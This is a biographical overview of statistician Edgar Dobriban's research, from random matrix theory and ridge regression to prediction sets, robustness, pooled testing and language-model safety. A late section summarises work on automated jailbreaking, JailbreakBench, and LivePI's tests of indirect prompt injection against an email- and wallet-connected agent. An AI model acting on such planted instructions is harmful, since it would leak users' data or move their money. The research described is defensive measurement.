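# Edgar Dobriban: career and research, from a Stanford doctorate to the Wharton School

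## Education and doctoral research, to 2017

Edgar Dobriban is a statistician who studies the theory of large data sets and the reliability of machine learning. In November 2026, his faculty page at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, listed him as an associate professor whose main post is in statistics and data science and who has a second one in computer and information science. As a doctoral student, he mostly studied how standard statistical methods behave when a data set has about as many variables as observations.

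Edgar Dobriban (originally spelled Dobribán Edgár) grew up in Romania with Hungarian as his first language. He earned a BA in mathematics at Princeton in 2012, then an MS in electrical engineering (2015) and a PhD in statistics (2017) at Stanford, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, which gave him an early-career prize in 2024. David Donoho, one of the founders of compressed sensing, supervised his doctorate. Stanford's statistics department gave him its Theodore W. Anderson Award for the best thesis in theoretical statistics.

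### A hardness proof in compressed sensing

Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements than the list has entries. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries, and the weights form a matrix Φ with one row per measurement and one column per entry. In general, many lists produce the same measurements, so the original can't be recovered from them alone. Recovery becomes possible when the list is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero, and Φ is suitable.

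In the year Dobriban finished at Princeton, he and three coauthors studied the condition that theorists most often impose on the matrix. As Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, define it, Φ has the restricted isometry property at level (K, δ) if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Φx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every vector x with at most K nonzero entries. In words, measuring a sparse vector nearly preserves its length. Two signals with at most K/2 nonzero entries each differ by a vector with at most K, so if δ is below 1 the matrix cannot send that difference to zero, and the two signals cannot produce the same measurements. When δ is small enough, fast algorithms such as basis pursuit also recover the signal stably.

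Random matrices usually have the property, but a particular one may not, so an engineer would like to test the matrix in hand. The obvious test is to check every choice of K columns, but with 100 columns and K = 10 there are about 17 trillion choices. Bandeira and colleagues proved that no fast test works for every matrix unless P = NP. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

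The proof starts from a problem that others had shown to be NP-hard, which is to decide whether a given integer matrix has K linearly dependent columns. Dividing the matrix by a large constant gives a matrix Φ for which the right-hand inequality of the restricted isometry property holds automatically. If K columns are dependent, Φ maps some nonzero sparse vector to zero, and the property fails for every δ below 1. If no K columns are dependent, each set of K columns has an associated determinant that is a positive integer, and therefore at least 1, which gives a small but explicit lower bound on the length of Φx. With δ just far enough below 1 to match that bound, a fast test for the property would also determine whether K columns are dependent.

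The four authors stressed that this result concerns the worst case. Some matrices are easy to verify, particularly when K is small, and the result left open whether a test could work for typical random matrices. It also left open whether a rougher test could work, because the δ in the proof is extremely close to 1, while recovery theorems need it well below 1. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) and *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (2020) later addressed these questions.

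### When variables are as numerous as observations

Dobriban's thesis, *Topics in high-dimensional asymptotics* (2017), concerns the setting in which the number of variables, p, and the number of observations, n, grow together and their ratio p/n tends to a constant γ. The covariance matrix computed from the sample converges to the true one in classical theory, where p stays fixed as n grows, but not in this setting.

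The failure is clearest in the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how much the data vary along each principal direction. If the variables are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, every true eigenvalue equals 1, but the sample eigenvalues spread over the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². This result, from Marchenko and Pastur (1967), is the starting point of Dobriban and Owen's *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017). The interval runs from 0.81 to 1.21 with a hundred observations per variable, from 0.25 to 2.25 with four, and from 0 to 4 when p = n. Pure noise then seems to vary strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others. Any method that divides by the eigenvalues, as ordinary least squares in effect does, breaks down when some of them approach zero.

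When variables are correlated, there is generally no such simple interval, and an equation defines the limiting spread of eigenvalues only implicitly. The thesis begins with a numerical method for solving this equation. Dobriban (2015) named the method Spectrode in *Efficient Computation of Limit Spectra of Sample Covariance Matrices*, and in his experiments it was several orders of magnitude faster and more accurate than existing methods. He then used it to build new tests for principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the few directions along which data vary most. *Sharp detection in PCA under correlations: all eigenvalues matter* (2016) treats the same problem, and its subtitle gives the conclusion. The last part of the thesis extends PCA to incomplete or blurred data. Iain Johnstone and Art Owen advised him alongside Donoho.

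### The ridge regression paper

In *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015), Dobriban and Stefan Wager, who was also at Stanford, used the same framework to derive exact results about prediction. They studied a standard linear model, y = x·w + ε, where y is the outcome, x holds the p variables, w holds their unknown coefficients and the noise ε has variance 1. They assumed that the coefficients are random, with mean zero and variance α²/p each, so that every variable has a small effect and α² measures the total strength of the signal. Much of high-dimensional statistics instead assumes that only a few variables matter. Dobriban and Wager called their assumption very strong, but noted that methods that use every variable do well in practice on problems such as classifying documents by word counts.

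Ridge regression estimates the coefficients by

ŵ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X is the n × p table of data, Y the list of outcomes and λ a penalty that the statistician chooses. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. A positive λ adds the same amount to every eigenvalue before the inversion, so none of them is close to zero, at the price of shrinking the estimated coefficients.

Dobriban and Wager asked how large the squared error is, on average, for a new observation. As p/n tends to γ, the best penalty is λ* = γ/α²: the weaker the signal, or the more variables per observation, the heavier the penalty. The error at that penalty tends to

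R* = 1 / (λ* v(−λ*)).

Here v(−λ) is the limit of the average of 1/(ℓ + λ) over the n eigenvalues ℓ of XXᵀ/n. For a finite sample, the error formula involves both the true and the sample covariance matrices, so it cannot be computed from the sample alone. A 2011 theorem of Ledoit and Péché removes the true matrix in the limit, so anyone who knows α² can compute the error from the sample eigenvalues.

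In a simple case, the variables are uncorrelated with variance 1, p = n and α² = 1. The best penalty is then λ* = 1. If m denotes v(−1), the prediction error is 1/m. Here m is also the limiting squared error of the estimated coefficients, and adding the noise gives a prediction error of 1 + m. Setting 1/m = 1 + m gives m = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.62, and a prediction error of (1 + √5)/2, about 1.62. Always predicting zero gives an error of 2, with 1 from the signal and 1 from the noise. No method can remove the noise, so the error can fall by at most 1, and ridge regression lowers it by about 0.38.

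Ordinary least squares has a limiting error of 1/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1, which grows without bound as p approaches n. The two formulas give these values for α² = 1:

| p/n | Ordinary least squares | Best ridge regression | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.59 | 2 |
| 1 | diverges | 1.62 | 2 |
| 2 | no unique solution | 1.78 | 2 |

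With ten observations per variable the choice of method hardly matters. With two, least squares is already no better than ignoring the data.

Others had already worked out the uncorrelated case, and the paper extended the analysis to any pattern of correlation. When the signal is very strong, the error of the best ridge regression stays bounded if γ < 1, grows like α if γ = 1 and grows like α² if γ > 1, whatever the correlations. This result essentially confirmed a conjecture by Liang and Srebro. The paper also found an exact tradeoff between prediction and estimation. Strong correlation makes outcomes easy to predict but makes it hard to tell which variable accounts for them. At γ = 1, the prediction error times the error in the coefficients equals α², as in the example, where 1.62 × 0.62 = 1.

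The formulas hold in a limit, but in simulations they already looked accurate with as few as 20 observations. The second half of the paper covers classification, where two correlation patterns that look alike by the usual summary measure led to very different error rates. The paper appeared in The Annals of Statistics in 2018.

### How many factors?

Factor analysis explains many measured variables by a few hidden factors. In its original application, from 1904, the variables were students' test scores and the factors were skills. The analyst has to decide how many factors to keep, which is difficult because noise alone can produce large sample eigenvalues.

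Parallel analysis, a popular method for choosing how many factors to keep, shuffles each column of the data separately. This preserves each variable's values but breaks the links between variables. The analyst then keeps only the factors that are stronger than their counterparts in the shuffled data. Textbooks recommended the method because it worked in trials, without a proof. Dobriban (2017) gave one in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*. Shuffling leaves the noise statistically unchanged but makes the signal resemble weak noise, so the shuffled data show the noise level. He proved that the method selects factors clearly above that level and rejects those clearly below it, provided there are many variables relative to observations and each factor affects more than a handful of variables.

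The same analysis revealed a weakness that he named shadowing. If one factor is very large, as when most stock prices move together, shuffling counts its variance as noise, which makes smaller factors, often the ones of interest, harder to detect. In a paper posted soon after he finished the doctorate, Dobriban and Owen replaced the shuffling with a threshold from Spectrode, which is faster and gives the same answer every time. To counter shadowing, they subtracted each factor they found before looking for the next. On data from the Human Genome Diversity Project, where the correct number of factors is unknown, they judged that this still kept too many, and they preferred a stricter version that they described as more accurate but conservative.

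### Borrowing evidence in genetics

The part of Dobriban's doctoral work with the most direct scientific use began with the genetics of people who live to 100. Geneticists compare their DNA with that of other people at more than 500,000 places. For each place they compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the variant has no connection with long life. If none of the variants mattered, a cutoff of 0.05 would still produce about 25,000 false findings. The Bonferroni method divides the cutoff by the number of tests, here to one in ten million, which limits the chance of any false finding (the family-wise error rate) to 5%. Studies of centenarians often have only a few hundred subjects, so few real effects produce p-values below that cutoff.

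In *Optimal Multiple Testing Under a Gaussian Prior on the Effect Sizes* (2015), Dobriban, Fortney and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each test by multiplying the Bonferroni cutoff by a weight based on independent earlier studies. The guarantee against false findings holds as long as the weights average 1, even if the earlier evidence is misleading. Previous work had found the best weights by assuming that the earlier studies revealed the effect sizes exactly, but Dobriban and colleagues objected that nobody would then need a new study. They instead gave each effect a normal distribution whose spread reflected the uncertainty. Finding the best weights then became a non-convex problem, a kind that is often intractable, but their nearly exact solution handled more than two million tests in a few seconds on a desktop computer. *Weighted mining of massive collections of p-values by convex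 optimization* (2016) continued this line of work.

Fortney, Dobriban and colleagues (2015) used the weights in *Genome-Wide Scan Informed by Age-Related Disease Identifies Loci for Exceptional Human Longevity*. They reasoned that a variant that raises the risk of a condition such as heart disease should be rarer among the very old, and drew their weights from 14 large analyses of diseases and related traits. They controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, at 10%. At that level, a standard analysis found one region of the genome linked to longevity. The weighted analysis found eight, and four of them held up in separate groups of long-lived people, with weaker support for a fifth. Two of the four were known from earlier longevity research; the new ones were the region that determines ABO blood type and another known as SH2B3/ATXN2. Because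 the weights must average 1, raising them for some variants lowers them for others, so a variant that lengthens life without affecting any of the diseases becomes harder to find.

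## The first years at Wharton, 2017 to 2024

Dobriban joined the Wharton School as an assistant professor of statistics in July 2017, according to *Edgar Dobriban*, a third-party profile on Coursalytics. The profile also lists visits to the Simons Institute in Berkeley in summer 2019 and the Institute for Advanced Study that fall. He was promoted to associate professor in 2023 or early 2024. Wojcik (2023), in *Edgar Dobriban Named 2023 Sloan Research Fellow*, still listed him as an assistant professor in February 2023, with a secondary appointment in computer and information science. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics called him an associate professor when it announced his 2024 prize.

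In his second year, Dobriban started a course on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The syllabus for its second edition, *STAT 991* (2019), describes a seminar in which groups of two or three students presented a topic over several lectures, with code demonstrations and proofs. Presentations counted for 80% of the grade, and he hoped they would lead to new research. One suggested topic was how to judge the certainty of a complex network's predictions, which soon became a main subject of his work. He has also taught probability, statistical inference and an honors introduction to business statistics.

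An early directory entry from Penn Arts & Sciences listed his interests as big data, random matrix theory and multiple testing. His current Wharton School profile lists uncertainty quantification, AI safety and robustness before high-dimensional asymptotics. His publication list shows how his interests changed. His first papers after the doctorate applied his thesis methods to computational problems. In *Asymptotics for Sketching in Least Squares Regression* (2019), he studied how much accuracy regression loses when a random projection first shrinks the data. *WONDER* (2020) concerns ridge regression on data split across several machines, where each machine fits its own share and a weighted average combines the results. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2020) explains mathematically why it helps to train a model on altered copies of its data, such as rotated images. From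 2022 he also worked on fairness, deriving the most accurate classifiers that satisfy a given limit on unequal treatment of demographic groups.

### Prediction sets when the data change

An image classifier normally returns one label, but it can instead return a prediction set, which may contain several labels and grows when the classifier is uncertain. A hospital could use such sets to alert a doctor whenever a dangerous diagnosis remains possible. This only helps if the set reliably contains the true answer, including on data unlike the training data. Sangdon Park, Insup Lee, Dobriban and Osbert Bastani, all at Penn, addressed this problem in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021).

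Their method works with any model that gives each possible label y a score f(x, y) for an input x. The prediction set contains every label whose score reaches a threshold τ:

C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ τ}.

A higher threshold gives smaller sets but more misses, where a miss is a case whose true label falls outside the set. To choose τ, the statistician uses calibration data, which are labeled examples kept out of the model's training. Since an unlucky calibration sample can make a poor threshold look good, the guarantee has two levels:

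P[ miss rate of C ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The miss rate refers to future cases, and the probability P refers to the random draw of the calibration data. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration samples produce sets that miss at most 10% of the time. Computer scientists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Statisticians have studied an equivalent guarantee for tolerance regions since the 1940s.

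When the data do not shift, a rule from an earlier paper by Park and others provides this guarantee. It takes the highest threshold that produces at most k misses among m calibration examples. Here k is the largest number for which a binomial variable with m trials and success probability ε is at most k with probability δ or less. If the true miss rate were above 10%, the chance of seeing no misses in 29 examples would be below 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. For δ = 0.05 and k = 0, the rule therefore needs at least 29 examples, since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052. Allowing one miss requires 46 examples. With 1,000 examples, the rule allows about 84 misses, and the allowed rate gets closer to 10% as the calibration set grows. The guarantee holds even though the threshold is chosen after looking at the data, because the sets only shrink as τ rises. The rule can therefore fail only if a threshold right at the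 10% limit also produces k or fewer misses by chance.

All of this assumes that future cases resemble the calibration data. Park and colleagues considered covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its label does not. For instance, a self-driving car may learn from images taken day and night but operate mostly at night. Engineers have labeled examples from the old mix but only unlabeled ones from the new mix.

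The correction uses importance weights. The weight w(x) is the probability of the input x under the new mix divided by its probability under the old one. If b is the largest weight, the algorithm keeps each calibration example with probability w(x)/b and discards the rest. The remaining examples form a random sample from the new mix, so the binomial rule applies to them. Suppose that half of 1,000 calibration images show night scenes, and that the car will meet night scenes 80% of the time. Night images have weight 1.6 and day images 0.4, so the algorithm keeps all 500 night images and on average 125 of the day images. Of the 625 that remain, 80% show night scenes. On average, the algorithm keeps m/b of the m calibration examples, so the sample becomes much smaller when the two mixes differ greatly.

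In practice nobody knows the weights. Park and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, used it to sort the examples into bins, and computed a range of plausible weights for each bin. They then gave each missed example the highest weight in its range and every other example the lowest, which makes the estimated miss rate as large as the ranges permit. The guarantee still holds if the ranges contain the true weights, which requires the input probabilities to vary smoothly within each bin. The researchers set the degree of smoothness by hand and left a rigorous way of estimating it to future work.

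They tested the method on DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles with 345 labels, and on altered versions of ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. They allowed a miss rate of 10% and set δ to one in 100,000. The table shows averages over 100 trials for six of the nine test settings.

| New data | Misses, uncorrected | Labels per set | Misses, corrected | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
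| Quick drawings | 6.9% | 5.9 | 6.7% | 6.1 |
| Sketches | 14.2% | 13.1 | 7.8% | 40.3 |
| Paintings | 15.9% | 15.4 | 7.6% | 52.8 |
| Infographics | 36.3% | 36.4 | 7.8% | 216.4 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 12.7% | 9.3 | 6.1% | 35.8 |
| ImageNet, adversarial images | 9.0% | 5.5 | 4.9% | 13.9 |

The uncorrected rule exceeded 10% in five of the nine settings, and the corrected rule in none. An earlier correction by Tibshirani and others, which has no separate confidence level δ, also exceeded 10% in five, though never by more than 1.6 percentage points. The new method was more reliable but produced larger sets. For infographics, the underlying classifier was wrong 71% of the time, and a user learns little more than that from a set of 216 labels out of 345. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so the sets may miss the correct label much more often for one kind of image than for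 another.

Dobriban soon helped establish a limit on such methods. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that when the shift is completely unknown, sets with the two-level guarantee are uninformative. He and his coauthors therefore developed methods whose guarantee holds approximately, with an error that vanishes as the amount of data grows.

### Accuracy against robustness

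The adversarial images in the table have tiny pixel changes chosen to fool the classifier. A standard network misclassified 99.97% of them before Park and colleagues adapted it. Engineers can train networks to resist such attacks, but these networks often classify ordinary images less accurately. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) asked in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* whether better training could prevent this loss of accuracy, and answered the question exactly for a simple model.

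The model has two classes. Inputs from the first are normally distributed around a point μ, and inputs from the second around −μ, both with variance 1 in every direction. A share π of all cases belongs to the first class. An attacker who sees the input can move it by any distance up to r. The standard risk is the probability of an error without an attack. The robust risk is the probability that the classifier makes an error without an attack or that the attacker can cause one.

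Only the position z of the input along the line through the two centers matters. The centers lie at m and −m, where m is the length of μ. Without an attacker, the best classifier chooses the first class when

z > q / (2m), with q = ln((1 − π)/π).

If the first class is rare, q is positive, and choosing that class requires stronger evidence. An attacker who pushes every input a distance r toward the wrong side effectively moves the two centers closer together, to m − r and −(m − r). The best robust classifier therefore uses the threshold q / (2(m − r)). If r is at least m, the attacker can make the classes indistinguishable, and no useful classifier exists.

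For classes of equal size, q = 0 and both thresholds are zero. The same classifier is then best with and without an attacker, so robustness costs no accuracy. For unequal classes the thresholds differ, and no classifier minimizes both risks. The paper's main example has m = 1, r = 0.5 and a first class that makes up 20% of cases. The thresholds are then 0.69 and 1.39, and the formulas give these error rates:

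| Classifier | No attack | Under attack | Rare class missed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Best against the attacker | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |
| Always choosing the larger class | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Under attack, the ordinary classifier does slightly worse than one that ignores the input. The robust classifier lowers the error under attack by about two percentage points, but it does so by misclassifying much of the rare class. If the rare class were patients with a disease, the robust classifier would miss 65% of them even without an attack.

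The hard part was proving that no classifier can avoid the trade-off. An ordinary classifier can decide about each point separately, but a robust one must also consider its decisions at all neighboring points. The proof uses a fact about the normal distribution. Among all regions with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when it expands by a distance r in every direction, so it is the region an attacker can exploit least. Dobriban and colleagues showed that for any classifier, including a deep network with unlimited data and computation, some classifier with a flat boundary does at least as well on both risks, which means the trade-off comes from the data and not from the training.

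The authors also studied three classes, placing one with 30% of the cases between two with 35% each. They found that a classifier can become more robust by never choosing the middle class. The best classifier can also change abruptly after a small change in the class sizes or the attacker's strength. These exact results assume normal distributions with a known shape, which real images only roughly resemble. But they show that class imbalance alone can create a trade-off, and many real data sets are imbalanced.

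### Pooled testing for Covid-19

During the pandemic, Dobriban also worked on how to screen many people with few tests. Laboratories can pool samples from several people and test the mixture. In the classic scheme, which Robert Dorfman proposed in the 1940s, each person belongs to one pool, and everyone in a positive pool then takes an individual test. Placing each person in two or three overlapping pools can further narrow down who may be infected, but many such designs require robots or fixed batch sizes. In *Group testing via hypergraph factorization applied to COVID-19*, Hong, Dey and colleagues (2022) proposed HYPER, a design that a technician can carry out by hand for any number of people.

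Their small example has 12 people and six pools, A to F, with each person in two pools. HYPER sorts the 15 possible pairs of pools into five groups of three, so that each group uses every pool exactly once. The first group is AB, CD and EF, and the second is BC, DF and AE. Mathematicians call this a factorization of a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points. The technician goes down the list, giving AB to the first person, CD to the second and so on, and starts again at the top if there are more than 15 people. Here each pool gets four people, and no two people share the same pair of pools. If pools B, C and D test positive, everyone in a negative pool is cleared, which leaves three people. Individual tests show that two of them are infected, bringing the total to nine tests instead of 12.

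The savings grow when infections are rare. If a small share p of people is infected, HYPER with two pools per person needs about 3p^(2/3) tests per person, compared with 2p^(1/2) for Dorfman's scheme, assuming perfect tests and the best pool sizes. At one infection per thousand people, HYPER needs about 30 tests per thousand people instead of 63.

Pooling also dilutes samples in practice, so Dobriban and his coauthors simulated an epidemic in which the infected share of the population rose from 0.03% to 2.46% over 50 days. With 96 people and 16 pools, HYPER screened about six times as many people per test as individual testing for much of that period. A leading alternative, which arranges the 96 samples in a grid and pools each row and column, screened about 4.8 times as many, mostly because its first round uses 20 tests rather than HYPER's 16. Individual testing found about 85% of infected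 people, and both pooling methods found roughly 10 percentage points fewer.

To weigh speed against missed cases, the authors multiplied the number of people screened by the share of infections found. With 12 tests a day and plenty of samples, HYPER scored 122 and individual testing scored 10. HYPER's lead was small in settings that suited its rivals. With 96 samples and 24 tests, for example, it scored 74.1 and the grid scored 71.1. When tests were less scarce, Dorfman's simple scheme, a special case of HYPER, was often the best choice. All these efficiency figures come from simulations, not laboratory use.

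### Collaborators, students and postdocs

Bastani belongs to Penn's computer science department and its PRECISE Center, and works on making machine learning trustworthy. Hamed Hassani, Dobriban's coauthor on robustness, is an associate professor of electrical and systems engineering who also holds appointments in computer science and statistics, according to the Wharton School's *Faculty Gallery*. He works on machine learning, optimization and information theory. Two other Penn colleagues, George Pappas and Eric Wong, became important to Dobriban's research on language models. Pappas is an engineer who works on control theory and robotics, and Wong is a computer scientist who studies the robustness of machine learning.

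Dobriban and Hassani co-supervised Xinmeng Huang, who completed a doctorate at Penn in 2024. Huang's thesis was on multitask learning, uncertainty quantification and the alignment of language models, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Xinmeng Huang*. The project's entry for Dobriban's supervisor, *David Leigh Donoho*, lists three academic descendants for Dobriban.

David Hong, the first author of the pooled testing paper and a coauthor of the robustness paper, came to Wharton as a National Science Foundation postdoctoral fellow. He names Dobriban as his host in *David Hong*. Hong is now an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Delaware. In the Wharton School's *Job Opening*, Dobriban and the biostatistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen have also advertised for a postdoc to work under both of them on subjects including causal inference and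 large language models.

### Honors

Five of Dobriban's awards date from 2023. The first announced was the New Researcher Award of the Bernoulli Society, an international association for probability and mathematical statistics. The society's *Winners of New Researcher Award 2023* (2022) lists him as one of three winners in mathematical statistics. In February 2023 he won a Sloan Research Fellowship, worth $75,000 over two years, as one of 126 fellows from more than 1,000 nominees. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2023) reported that the Sloan Foundation chose him in mathematics, for work on machine learning, random matrix theory and uncertainty quantification.

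In the same year, Dobriban received the Emerging Leader Award from the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies (COPSS) and an Early Career Program Award from the US Army Research Office. The International Chinese Statistical Association gave him its 2023 Outstanding Young Research Award for his contributions to statistical and machine learning theory and methods.

In 2024 he received the Peter Gavin Hall Early Career Prize, which the Institute of Mathematical Statistics gives each year to one researcher within eight years of the doctorate. The citation covers his earlier work on ridge regression and multiple testing and his later work on prediction sets, robustness, fairness and pooled testing.

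## Research on the safety and reliability of language models, 2023 to 2026

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. From 2023 on, Dobriban applied his earlier questions about classifiers to these models. In his work on robustness he had studied what an attacker can achieve by changing the pixels of an image, and he now studied the same problem for an attacker who chooses words. His prediction sets had relied on a fixed list of labels. Because questions to a language model have no fixed list of answers, and the same answer can take many forms, he and his coauthors needed other ways to measure uncertainty.

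### Attacks and how to measure them

A jailbreak is an input that gets around a language model's training to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Dobriban wrote *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* with Patrick Chao, Alexander Robey, Hamed Hassani, George Pappas and Eric Wong. The paper showed that researchers could automate the search for jailbreaks.

In 2024, Dobriban and other researchers released JailbreakBench, a benchmark for attacks that try to make language models answer requests they should refuse, and for defenses against those attacks. Many groups were publishing such work, but they used different requests, model settings and definitions of success, so one attack could seem stronger than another because of how it was tested. JailbreakBench gave researchers a shared list of requests, fixed settings for querying the models, a common way of judging the responses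 and a public record of results.

As of 2026, both works are mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models they tested. Testing has also moved toward AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. An agent may follow instructions an attacker has planted in material it reads, a risk known as indirect prompt injection. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) measured this risk for an agent program called OpenClaw. It used a real virtual machine with working test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited sum, whereas most earlier tests ran in simulations.

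Their 169 tests cover seven channels and five harmful goals, such as leaking protected information or transferring money. An attack counts as a success only if the planted material influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% across five language models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Messages from unverified members of a group chat worked against every model. These messages make up only 15 tests, so the overall rates depend heavily on the mix of channels.

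Zhao and colleagues also tried a defense that filters what the agent reads and checks each action before it runs, with a person reviewing suspicious ones. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defense stopped every harmful action in the tests and interrupted 1% of 899 actions during harmless work. They tailored the defense to these tests and warn against treating the result as a general safety claim.

### A safety floor with one round of training

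Developers usually adjust a model's behavior with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers from these comparisons, and further training (fine-tuning) shifts the language model toward high scores. A single score can't capture everything that people want, and the most helpful answer to a dangerous question may be the least safe. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, therefore treated safety as a constraint:

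maximize E[r] − β·KL(π, π₀), subject to E[g] ≥ E₀[g] + b.

Here π₀ is the original model and π is the new one, while r scores an answer's helpfulness and g scores its safety. E is the average over the new model's answers, and E₀ is the average over the original's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for this difference. The constraint requires average safety to improve by at least b.

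The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add λ times the safety score to the helpfulness score, where λ ≥ 0 is called a multiplier. If λ is too small, the model falls below the safety floor, and if it is too large, the model is less helpful than it could be while still meeting the floor. Earlier methods alternated between adjusting λ and the model, which took a lot of computation and was often unstable.

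Huang and colleagues found a way to compute λ before any training. Let h = g − E₀[g] − b be an answer's safety relative to the floor. For any given λ, the best model has a known form: it multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp((r + λh)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the problem gives the dual function

D(λ) = β · average over prompts of ln E₀[exp((r + λh)/β)],

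where E₀ now averages over the original model's answers to one prompt. For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least as large as the best value that the constrained problem allows. The smallest D(λ) equals that value, provided some model can exceed the floor, and the λ that achieves it is the right multiplier.

The formula uses only answers from the original model, so researchers can collect and score these once and then minimize D. The minimization is easy because D is convex (any local minimum is also the global minimum) and has only one unknown per constraint. One ordinary round of fine-tuning with the combined score r + λg then solves the original problem.

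In a small example, a prompt has two possible answers, and the original model gives each with probability 1/2. The first has helpfulness 1 and safety −1, and the second has helpfulness 0 and safety 1. With β = 1 and a floor of 0 for average safety,

D(λ) = ln(½·exp(1 − λ) + ½·exp(λ)).

This is smallest when the two exponents are equal, which gives λ = 1/2. Both answers then have a combined score of 1/2, so their probabilities stay equal and average safety is 0. Without the floor, the probability of the first answer would rise to 73% and average safety would fall to −0.46. A floor of 0.2 would raise the multiplier to about 0.70 and lower the probability of the first answer to 40%.

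In the main experiment, the researchers used a version of Alpaca, a small open model that sometimes gives unsafe answers, to generate 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They computed multipliers for eight safety margins and fine-tuned a model with each. The measured gains in safety were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly met their floors. The same safety model scored the answers for both training and evaluation, so the results show that the optimization works but are weaker evidence that people would find the answers safe. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4-turbo, the method produced safer models than the other methods tested at any given level of helpfulness.

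A second version of the method works directly from human comparisons, without scoring models. It performed slightly worse and first requires one model trained for helpfulness and another for safety. All the experiments used a single safety constraint. The floor applies to average safety, so a model can meet it and still give some unsafe answers.

### Ranking answers by uncertainty

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. This is hard to check for written answers, which can be partly correct. Researchers have also proposed many measures of uncertainty with different scales. One is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model assigned its answer a low probability. Another is semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning.

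Earlier comparisons of uncertainty measures for language models used a cutoff to label each answer right or wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that the choice of cutoff could change which measure came out best. For GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia questions, the negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other measures with a cutoff below 0.2 and best with one above 0.8. They proposed a simpler requirement called rank-calibration, under which more uncertain answers should be worse on average.

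Let U be the uncertainty of a randomly chosen answer, U′ that of another, and q(u) the average correctness of answers with uncertainty u. The rank-calibration error is

E |P(q(U′) ≥ q(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U)|,

where the probabilities refer to U′ and the average to U. For a given answer, the second probability is the share of answers that are no more uncertain. The first is the share with an expected correctness at least as high. If correctness falls steadily as uncertainty rises, the two shares are equal and the error is 0. A measure that contains no information has an error of 1/2.

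In practice, the researchers sort the answers by uncertainty into equal-sized groups, then compare each group's rank by uncertainty with its rank by average correctness. Suppose four groups, from least to most uncertain, have average correctness 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. The first and last groups are in the right place, but the middle two are swapped. Each of those is off by one place out of a possible three, so the error is (0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/4, or about 0.17.

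The tests covered GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama 2. The table shows the errors for Llama 2's chat version on three sets of questions, with correctness measured by word overlap with a reference answer. The last column is a measure of how much repeated answers disagree.

| Questions | Negative log-likelihood | Semantic entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
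| Natural Questions | 0.211 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| SQuAD | 0.053 | 0.210 | 0.179 |

No measure was best on all three sets. Negative log-likelihood, for example, did well on two and badly on the third, so a developer would have to test a measure on the kind of question that users will ask. In one case of poor ranking, GPT-3.5 correctly named Roberta Flack as the singer of two hit songs, but semantic entropy placed this answer among the 14% most uncertain.

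Huang and colleagues could also improve a poor measure by replacing each uncertainty value with the average correctness of similar answers in separate data. For semantic entropy on an open-ended task, this lowered the error from 0.113 to 0.063. They did not use human graders, and they left a full statistical analysis of the estimated error to others. Rank-calibration is a weaker property than calibration because it indicates which answers deserve more trust but not how likely each is to be right.

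### Watermarks that survive editing

A watermark is a statistical signal that a model's provider hides in generated text so that a program can later recognize it. In *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2024) built one from an error-correcting code, which engineers use to send data over noisy lines. Such a code turns a short string of bits into a longer one, the codeword, which is redundant enough that a receiver can recover the original even if a few bits arrive wrong.

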